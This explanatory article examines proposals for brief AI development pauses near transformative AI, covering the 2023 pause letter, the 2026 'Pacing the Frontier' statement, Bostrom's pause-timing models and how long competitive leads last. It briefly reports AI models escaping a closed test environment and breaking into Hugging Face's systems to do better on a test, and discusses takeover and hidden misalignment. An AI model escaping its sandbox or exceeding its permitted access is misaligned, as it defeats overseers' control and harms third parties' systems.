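# Short safety pauses at the threshold of transformative AI

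## What a safety buffer of months is

A safety buffer is a deliberate delay in AI development, lasting from a few weeks to about a year, at the threshold, the stage when AI is about to automate AI research or to surpass human experts in general. During the delay, developers use their staff and computers for safety research, testing and security. The proposal is much narrower than the better-known calls to stop AI, because developers change nothing until the threshold is near and resume development once the buffer ends. In 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies began to argue for slowing down at this stage, and one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began to try it on a small scale.

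### Transformative AI and the fear of losing control of it

Transformative AI is AI that can do most of the work people do remotely at a computer, and so could change the world as much as an industrial revolution. AI research is itself this kind of work. Superintelligence is a later stage, when AI is far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. One of the main disagreements in the field is how long it would take to get from transformative AI to superintelligence.

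People who expect a short step usually have recursive self-improvement in mind, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. A weak form of it already exists. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) defines full recursive self-improvement as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. Models cannot do that yet, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks they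 could soon.

*The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, collects remarks in which the policy analyst Samuel Hammond connected this to delay. Until recently, the slow pace of human work naturally left gaps between models, which researchers used to probe the new model, design better tests and harden their systems. Fully automating AI research would close those gaps. Hammond expected that jumps in ability that used to take three to six months would then come at least every 24 hours, and he wanted companies to create artificial "buffers" between them. The 24-hour figure is a guess, but even if the jumps came once a month, a team that needed six weeks to test each model would never catch up.

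Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. The most common example in 2026 came from OpenAI, which disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a closed test environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the open internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told the models to do this, and they were trying to do better on the test. Testing may also miss misalignment because, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, it can stay hidden until a system gets more autonomy or capability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents, no better aligned but more skilled, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars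 of damage.

Takeover risk is the chance that misaligned AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future. Nobody knows how to measure it, and guesses vary widely. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, reproduces a comment from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of the AI companies. Soares describes the experts as split between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilization (a slightly different question) at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%.

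Self-improvement makes misalignment worse because a misaligned model that does much of the work of building its successor may pass the flaw on, while the humans who could have caught it read a shrinking share of that work. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Nolan that it is "insane" to hand control to self-improving AI that is not clearly aligned.

### Four things a developer can delay

People who say "pause" mean quite different things by it, and a good deal depends on which.

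In the widest form of pause, a company stops all capability research, meaning any work to make its models more capable, but keeps its existing products and safety work going. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in the summer of 2026 that the situation had become so dangerous that a company should do this even if it had to act alone, and that stopping would make it easier for others to follow. That August, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded a pause from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and reminded them of their own promises. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures, and Meta and OpenAI had made similar pledges in 2025 for AI that reached a "critical" level of risk. thezvi did not yet agree with Irving, but was a lot less confident about that than two weeks before. Much of the work that makes a model more reliable also makes it more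 capable, so a company that has stopped "capability research" may look, from outside, a lot like one that has not.

A company can instead hold back a single training run. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model, and the later stages have to wait for it. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the time to improve the next model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a model, from theft. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training as well. A company that holds back one run can still run smaller experiments and keep improving its existing models.

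A waiting period begins when training ends. For a fixed time, the developer may test the new model but may not use it to improve later ones. Anthropic has set this time at 14 days, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90. During the wait, the company's researchers keep using the previous model, which is only a little worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months.

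Finally, a company can finish a model and not release it. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier (most capable) models until it has better misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. A release delay protects the public from people who would misuse the model, but it does very little about recursive self-improvement, because the developer can keep using the model in its own research. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which is closer to a waiting period.

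Company leaders mostly avoid the word "pause" and talk of "pacing". Amodei wrote in September 2026 that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. Pacing, in this sense, does not mean halting training or technical progress. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published two months later, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but also announces the pretraining delay. The contradiction is mostly in the wording, because Amodei rejects a stop to the whole field, and the delay pauses one training run for six weeks. Dean Ball of OpenAI has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than that of mid-2026.

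### Months beside years and decades

A buffer of months is at the short end of a wide range of proposals. Amodei hopes that pacing as a whole might provide "an extra year or two". In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, requested a pause of at least six months. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, with some 134,000 signatures, demands a prohibition with no end date, until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be safe and strong public support for building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thought in 2023 that six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt, because alignment might take decades to solve. The disagreement is partly about how hard the safety problem is and partly about what the world will accept. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals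 Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry: if someone can build a technology, sooner or later someone will, and anyone who believes that will regard an indefinite pause as impractical and look for a shorter one.

### The open letter of March 2023

The idea of a pause lasting months reached the general public on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute called on every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety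 protocols, audited by outsiders, so that any system built under them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research and the sale of existing products could continue.

A week later, the Future of Life Institute's staff added details in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They said the amount of computation in a training run could serve as the measure of "more powerful than GPT-4". They did not think six months was long enough for other countries to catch up. They also conceded that the government measures they wanted, including new regulators and liability for harm caused by AI, would take longer than six months.

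The letter gathered 31,810 signatures. The signers included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, who had advised on the draft, as well as Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) sent 143 emails to people near the top of the list, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signers. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. They wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and one of them, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and self-selected, but it draws on the experts whose names gave the letter its weight.

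No pause followed the letter. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the work was "still charging ahead", although the letter had made it more respectable to voice fears about AI. After a year, the letter's organizer, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter*, the institute's own assessment, that the companies had not paused and had if anything sped up.

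Some of the people who ignored the request objected to its timing. Altman said the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Looking back in 2026, Amodei thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. In his view, the models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone in a sustained way or to act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. A safety buffer is a pause of roughly the length the institute proposed, but at a later date.

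### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026

Three years later, a similar request came from inside the companies. Axios reports that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, employees of rival companies published a short joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities then growing faster than anyone can understand or control. They argue that society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and the world has no tools for slowing everyone together. Their one request is that the US government support an international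 effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The statement had 1,224 signers the day after publication and later reached 1,386. Amodei signed, as did Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. On the first evening, according to a tally relayed by thezvi, the signers included 546 people at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, including DeepMind, or about 4% of the three workforces by LinkedIn's figures. The share among senior researchers was much higher. SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI, was notably absent.

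Signing the text did not mean asking for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later, with a third party to support it. The text does not specify a date or length for a slowdown, what would trigger one, or who would check that companies complied. The signers want different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. Ball does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

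thezvi regards the vagueness as deliberate and right, because it let people sign who agreed on the need to prepare and on little else. Soares finds the result mealy-mouthed. The phrase "address emerging risks", in Soares's reading, covers both models that break into other companies and machines that replace humanity, and a reader can pick whichever is more comfortable. Soares also doubts that the other two uses of the time which the signers mention, security measures and stronger oversight, would do any good once recursive self-improvement is properly under way. That second objection is the more serious one for a safety buffer. Looser wording may well have been the price of so many signatures, but a buffer is worth having only if there is something useful to do in it.

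A company or government that wanted to turn the statement into a plan would have to settle several questions that the signers did not. It would have to explain why the delay should come at the threshold, when the signers of the institute's 2023 letter wanted one immediately, and estimate how many months the leading developer can pause before a rival overtakes it. It would also have to decide in advance what starts the buffer, whether a test score, an accident or the share of research that AI already does, because the threshold may be hard to recognize from close up. Researchers would need a list of work that they can finish during the buffer and could not have done earlier. The plan would also need a way to end the buffer, since the 2023 letter had a starting date and a minimum length but no test for when training could resume.

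## The argument for pausing late and briefly

The most detailed argument for a short pause at the threshold is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026). Bostrom, who is better known for warning that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, compares building it to a risky heart operation. The patient may die on the table, but will die before long without surgery. Waiting for a better surgeon can make sense, but not for too long, because the disease may kill the patient first. The disease stands for the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur each day, most of which a well-aligned superintelligence might prevent by curing illness and ageing. Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence built, if they care only about how long and how well they live.

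Bostrom answers with a series of models. In all of them, "launch" means deploying the system at full scale, and a catastrophe is a launch that kills everyone. He refers to both AGI (artificial general intelligence) and superintelligence without defining them, because he thinks the argument does not depend on where the line between them falls.

### Launching now or never

The simplest model has two options: launch superintelligence at once or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1 / 0.0007).

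If x is the chance of catastrophe, launching gives each person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. So launching raises expected lifespan when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Most of this comes from the cure for ageing. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would fall to 33%. It would rise to 67% if those lives were also twice as good.

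The 97% figure has been heavily criticized. One reader pointed out that the arithmetic is the same for a 97% chance that everyone dies and for a plan that certainly kills 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous. Bostrom answered that the figure marks where expected lifespan stops rising, and that he does not mean a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between letting a technology develop and killing people by lottery, even if the expected numbers match. The simple model is therefore a reason to count the deaths that come from waiting, and very little else. Bostrom tries to address timing in his later models.

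### Counting only people who are alive now

In all the models, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who already exist and gives no weight to people who might be born later. This restriction matters more than any of the numbers. The surgery comparison is also weakest here, because a patient's children go on living if the patient dies in surgery, whereas a failed launch ends everything that people might have wanted to leave behind.

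Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to the restriction and finds it odd coming from Bostrom, whose earlier work did so much to put future generations at the center of ethics. He adds that Bostrom mostly measures people's well-being and leaves out their preferences. He expects that ordinary people would find it crazy to be asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a shot at living to 1,000, rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He would also want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before any launch, and Bostrom does not discuss consent.

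Bostrom replied to similar complaints from readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible mixed view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies before combining them. He agrees that people want their children to have happy lives, which favors waiting, but adds that they also want this for their parents, which favors hurrying. On who should decide, he points out that a surgical patient normally makes the final choice, and that working out the trade-offs can inform that choice without taking it away.

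Haggstrom also predicts that readers will come away with the impression that speed is good, and he accuses Bostrom of leaving himself room to answer objections by saying that he was only exploring one moral view. Another critic made much the same prediction, which Bostrom called "plausible". Bostrom had meant to analyze the question from the standpoint of humanity's long-term survival as well, but left that out because the paper was getting too long.

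An analysis that counts future generations would look very different. Bostrom showed in 2003 that such an analysis can justify even very long delays if they lower the chance of extinction. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder weighs the one-off risk of launching against the risk that something else destroys humanity during the wait. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more. A few percent is far below 97%, and most of the difference comes from whose lives are counted.

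### Waiting while safety improves

In Bostrom's next model, people can choose when to launch. Two things happen while they wait. Safety researchers reduce the chance of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year, and people keep dying at the ordinary rate, which Bostrom sets at 1 in 40 per year. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, m₀ the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. (If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g).) The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

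t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

and if this comes out at zero or less, they should launch at once.

Each year of waiting gives each person a 2.5% chance of dying before the cure arrives. Under the formula, waiting another year is therefore worthwhile only as long as that year of safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points.

If a system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and safety work cuts that risk by only 1% a year, from 20% to 19.8%, waiting a year does far more harm than good, and the best choice is to launch immediately. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best wait is 8.1 months, and at 50% a year it is 2.6 years. But at 90% a year the best wait falls to 1.3 years, and at 99% to 9.5 months, because researchers finish most of the useful work so quickly. The best wait is long when the starting risk is high and progress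 is steady but slow. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, for example, it is 9.4 years.

It is hard to conclude much beyond this pattern, because the numbers change a lot as Bostrom makes the model more realistic. With a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, the best wait starts at 8.1 months. It grows to 2.6 years when he discounts the future at 3% a year, so that a year of life some 23 years away counts half as much as one now. It falls to zero if he also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good. When he then accounts for most people's unwillingness to bet their life on a coin flip to double it, the wait rises to 1.1 years.

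Bostrom's model also overstates the death rate, at least for short waits. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, whatever their age. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of a world population of some 8 billion. The real rate is lower because deaths are mostly among the old, and most people are not old. Less than a third as many people would therefore die during a short pause as the model assumes. With the real rate in the same formula, the best wait for a 20% risk that halves every year rises from 2.6 years to more than four.

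The formula does not postpone the launch forever, although some readers thought it did and saw this as a more serious flaw. They argued that if the best wait today is three years, it will still be three years next year, because the people alive then will also have 40 years left on average. They overlooked the fall in risk during the wait. If a 20% risk halves every year, the best wait is 2.6 years. A year later the risk is 10% and the same formula gives 1.6 years, so the launch date does not change.

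As a worry about people, though, endless delay has some merit, and Bostrom raises it himself in a footnote. He compares it to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. When the launch date arrives, the decision-makers may think "not today", and think so again on the next date. This could happen even if everyone is rational, because the people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very sick. It may be in their own interest to wait for decades, and by then a new group with the same interest will have replaced them. Bostrom expects competition would normally prevent endless delay. He is more concerned about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over the date.

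### Pausing once the system exists

The analysis so far has assumed that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom's case for pausing late depends on dropping that assumption and dividing the time before launch into two phases: the years before the system exists, and the deliberate pause between its completion and its full deployment.

Before a transformative AI system exists, safety researchers can only study weaker predecessors, develop theory, and invent methods that they hope will carry over. Their tests are limited because they do not know which algorithms or designs the final system will use. Once it exists, they can run it in a closed environment, look for ways it fails, raise its abilities slowly, build oversight around the actual model, and use it to speed up the research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". Progress then slows because researchers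 do the most promising things first. The remaining problems are harder and may eventually need basic research or a new kind of system.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. The table below lists the paper's best pauses, counted from the day the system exists. They take into account the 3% discount rate, the better life after launch and the aversion to gambling, and they assume that the risk falls by 5% a year until the system arrives.

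| Chance of catastrophe if launched today | System exists now | In 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no pause | no pause | no pause | no pause |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 1.2 months | no pause |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 9.4 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 11.1 months |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
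| 95% | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

A pause of about five weeks is best only if the starting risk is low and researchers have had ten years to lower it further. Pauses of months are best when the risk is low or moderate, and pauses of several years when it is very high and there has been little time to prepare. Soares describes two camps of experts, one that puts the risk at 2–20% and another that puts it above 90%. In the first column, the best pause is at most 1.3 years for the lower range of estimates and more than six years for the higher.

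The same few numbers keep coming up because they follow from Bostrom's assumptions about how long each period lasts and how fast progress is within it, which he chose rather than measured. The period of fastest progress lasts 3.6 months, the next ends at 1.3 years, and the one after that ends at 6.3 years. The rate of progress drops suddenly at each of these points, so the best moment to launch is often right at the drop. If the period of fastest progress lasted two years, the best pause would often be two years as well. The model therefore supports pausing for as long as safety work is going unusually fast, but it can't be used to predict how long that will be.

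Even with the windfall, the risk at launch can be high. The first 3.6 months of the pause cut the risk by 30%, and the full 1.3 years cut it by a little less than half. A system that starts with a 20% risk still has a risk of about 10% when the pause ends, and one that starts at 50% is still at 26%. Under Bostrom's assumptions, launching is then the best choice, because another year at the slow rate would lower the 10% risk by only half a percentage point, or the 26% risk by 1.3 points, while people kept dying and the benefits were delayed further.

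Somebody who also cared about future generations would wait longer. Suppose that all other dangers together give humanity a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, and that there is no discounting. By Binder's logic, waiting is then worth it until a year of safety work reduces the risk from AI by less than about 0.1 percentage points. With Bostrom's own rates and a 20% starting risk, reaching that point takes more than thirty years, compared with 1.3. The 0.1% is only an illustration, but any number near it gives a pause of decades. In this model, a short pause is best mainly for people who want to be alive to enjoy the result. Anybody who wants a safety buffer for the sake of humanity's future needs another reason to keep it short, such as competition.

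Bostrom also considers whether people should make the system arrive sooner if they could, and finds that in many cases they should. If the system would normally arrive in ten years and the starting risk is 20%, the best plan is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, since safety work is faster with the real system in hand. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Believing that safety work speeds up once the system exists is enough to favor the pause, but favoring hurrying to build it also requires believing that deaths during the wait outweigh whatever researchers and governments would have done with the extra years.

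### Whether the real system is the best thing to study

The windfall is an assumption, but Amodei makes it too. He thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and he wrote in September 2026 that current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. His company kept building models through 2023, so he has an interest in believing this. Still, the swarm of agents that broke into Hugging Face supports his point, because researchers could only imagine such behavior when models were too weak to produce it.

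Amodei and Bostrom agree that a pause in 2023 would have come too early, but they disagree about the best time for one. Bostrom expects rapid progress on safety once the system that people will launch is available to study. Amodei thinks such progress is already possible, and wants the extra time to come before models reach critical levels of capability. If he is right, safety work before the system exists is no longer as slow as Bostrom supposes, which weakens the case for rushing to finish the system.

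Studying the real system is also dangerous. In Bostrom's models all of the risk comes at launch, so a finished system can sit in a laboratory for 1.3 years without hurting anyone. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, in an environment that was supposed to be closed. A developer may also use the new system to build its successor long before the public sees it, which in effect launches the system inside the company. Bostrom concedes that there may be no single moment of launch, and thinks the basic trade-off would still hold if the process were more gradual. I think he is right about the trade-off, but the best time to pause may change. If danger starts to build up before the system is finished, the best time is earlier, when the system is strong enough to be informative and still weak enough to contain. Deciding which capabilities mark that point is part of designing the buffer.

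### If medicine or war changes the death rate

The downside of waiting in these models is that people die in the meantime, so the best length of pause can depend on the death rate. Bostrom considers the extreme case in which medicine lowers the death rate to its post-launch level of 1 in 1,400 as soon as the system exists, before anyone launches it. For a system that exists now, the best pause stays at 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20%, but grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the risk is 50%, and from 6.3 to 18 years if it is 80%.

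Although hardly anyone is dying any more, the discount rate keeps the pauses from being longer, because people still want the better life soon. When Bostrom halves the rate to 1.5%, the pauses for these three risks become 5.1, 14.9 and 33.8 years. Even before the medicine arrives, it could make sense to wait 50 years for AI if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, since most of them could expect to live to see AI.

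Critics complained that Bostrom models the speed of safety work in eight scenarios but never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough in longevity is. The complaint is fair, because readers need that probability to judge how much weight the short pauses deserve. Bostrom replied with general remarks and apologized for giving no numbers. He said longevity research has been slow so far, though AI might speed it up before full superintelligence arrives. He took this as one more reason to put any pause as late as possible.

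He also thinks a sudden change in the death rate around the threshold is more likely to be for the worse. New treatments need long clinical trials, whereas AI systems just short of superintelligence could soon help people make biological weapons, or set off a major war. If the death rate doubled, the best pause at 20% would shrink from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. But a shorter pause is only better if launching would end the danger. If people are dying because AI has spread too fast, a pause that also slowed the spread would save some of them, and Bostrom's calculation leaves that out.

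### If nobody knows the risk

The pauses in the table assume that the planner knows the starting risk, which nobody does. Bostrom therefore adds a version in which the planner treats seven starting risks, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely and learns from tests. Researchers run a test each time safety work has lowered the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with an 80% risk will usually fail, while systems with 10% and 20% risks will both usually pass. The tests are therefore good for spotting very dangerous systems but not much use for telling a fairly safe system from a somewhat dangerous one.

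The best plan is then a rule that sets the length of the pause according to test results. Testing can lengthen the pause. In the scenario from the first column of the table, it raises the average time between the system's creation and its launch from 3.9 to 5.05 years, and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If safety work stays at 10% a year in the later period, good results bring the launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2, at slightly higher risk.

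Bostrom's averages mostly don't support a pause of months. In six of his eight scenarios with tests, the average pause is longer than a year. It is about 11 months in another, and three months only where researchers have already had twenty years of fairly good progress. The averages are this long because the seven starting risk levels average a pessimistic 50%. A planner who was confident that the risk was near 5% would pause much more briefly. But someone who has no idea what the risk is, and who accepts everything else in the model, should plan on a pause of a year or more and be ready to end it early.

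### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom stresses that nobody can set the launch date at will, although the argument so far assumes that someone can. He also stresses that the models do not support any particular policy by themselves, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, might go wrong, some of which are mainly about timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If chips and algorithms keep improving while training stops, developers may make a sudden leap when they resume, which could be riskier than steady progress.

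Other risks on the list depend on who imposes the pause. Work may move to less careful developers or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military, where there is less openness and perhaps less competent safety work. Governments might build an extensive system of control to enforce the pause, or let a short moratorium become a permanent ban.

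One reader dismissed most of the list as straw men and thought that a pause in 2026 could hardly come too early. Bostrom gives no probabilities, so the list cannot show that pausing is a bad idea overall. It does give reasons to prefer some pauses over others. A few months of chip improvements make for a much smaller leap than ten years of them, and a company that stops on its own requires no new police powers.

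For these reasons, Bostrom is fairly supportive of a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to do safety work. Such a pause needs no regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He is more wary of a moratorium imposed by one government, and of an international ban, which would avoid some of the problems of a national one but is the most likely of the three to become permanent. If American and Chinese projects are so close that neither has a lead to use, he thinks both might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest data centers are idle. When he wrote the paper, he was unsure who was ahead and estimated any lead at "a small number of months". According to his table, that would be long enough for the best pause if the risk is 5%, but probably not if it is 20%.

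## How much delay competition allows

Bostrom's preferred kind of pause, in which the leading developer uses up its lead, can't last longer than the lead. A developer's lead is the time its nearest follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, calls a pause within that limit "burning a lead". A developer that stops for longer loses first place and most of its influence over how others build the next systems.

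### The lead as a budget

Suppose a company has just built a model at the threshold and its nearest rival is six months behind. If the company stops for four months while the rival keeps going at the same speed, the company will still be two months ahead when it starts again. If it stops for eight months, the rival catches up after six months and spends the last two building systems more powerful than any the company has studied.

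The company would be unwise to use its whole six-month lead on the pause, because it will still need to test and monitor each new model afterwards, work that a less careful rival might skip. If this work makes the company 20% slower than the rival, a remaining lead of two months will last ten months (2 / 0.2) before the rival catches up. If it makes the company half as fast, the same lead will last only four months. With no lead left, the company falls behind as soon as it resumes. A reserve matters even more if the pause ends in a handoff, when humans let AI systems manage further AI development and its safety, because those systems will need time to make their own successors safe. A six-month lead might therefore allow a pause of about four months.

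Whatever the company learns in those four months protects only its own systems. A rival whose training methods produce misaligned models will be just as dangerous when it catches up, unless it adopts what the company has learned. Amodei has some hope that rivals would. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says that after a few such conversations those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This may well work for practices that are easy to adopt and help with hiring. It would be harder to persuade a company that has just taken the lead to adopt a method that makes training 20% slower.

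Carlsmith also points out that if every company races to build a lead it can later use to pause, none of them may end up with much of a lead.

### How large the leads are

When Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026, he estimated that the top American companies are usually within a few months of each other and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). These are an insider's estimates, given without a method. He called six weeks "very substantial" relative to these leads, and it would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

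Public test scores suggest that the lead of one American company over another can be smaller still. The research group Epoch AI rates models on an overall scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and that Google was closer to the top than at any time since February. Three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record. On this measure, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a lead to give up in October, and a single release then put Anthropic ahead.

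Most of the evidence on China comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures how many days before an open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well. The scores come from an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days at its release a month earlier, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

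The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of Epoch AI's index that measures hacking skills and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of 6–7 months earlier. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the same model at Anthropic and found that it could build complete cyberattacks by itself, about five months after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so.

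These figures range from two to seven months, and all rely on the dates when companies announced or released their models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the American lead could be longer than it looks. It could also be shorter, because Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models private too, according to Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026).

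A bigger problem for planning a pause is that the measurements show how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, while a company that wants to pause needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two numbers are equal only if the follower advances as fast as the leader did. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, and a follower that got the same boost would close a six-month gap in about three months. But a follower has weaker models to help it, and may be slower than the leader was. Near the threshold, where AI's share of the research is changing fast, a measured lead of six months is at best a rough guide to how long the follower will take.

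### What makes a lead longer or shorter

The lead should depend heavily on how much computing power each side has. Carlsmith uses an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, if the leader stops, a follower with a tenth as much computing power would need a little over two years to catch up, and one with a hundredth as much would need about four and a half. Carlsmith adds that algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, or faster if AI does the research.

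Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. China has received about a seventh as much as the United States, so by the same arithmetic it should be nearly two years behind. This comparison is crude, partly because several American companies share the 72%. Even so, Chinese models are much less than two years behind, so something other than China's own chips must be helping them.

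Anthropic thinks Chinese companies have two workarounds. The first is access to American chips that the US government tries to keep from them. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers. This was possible because American export law, as it stood in May, covered chip sales but not remote access. The second workaround is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says Chinese companies do this through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

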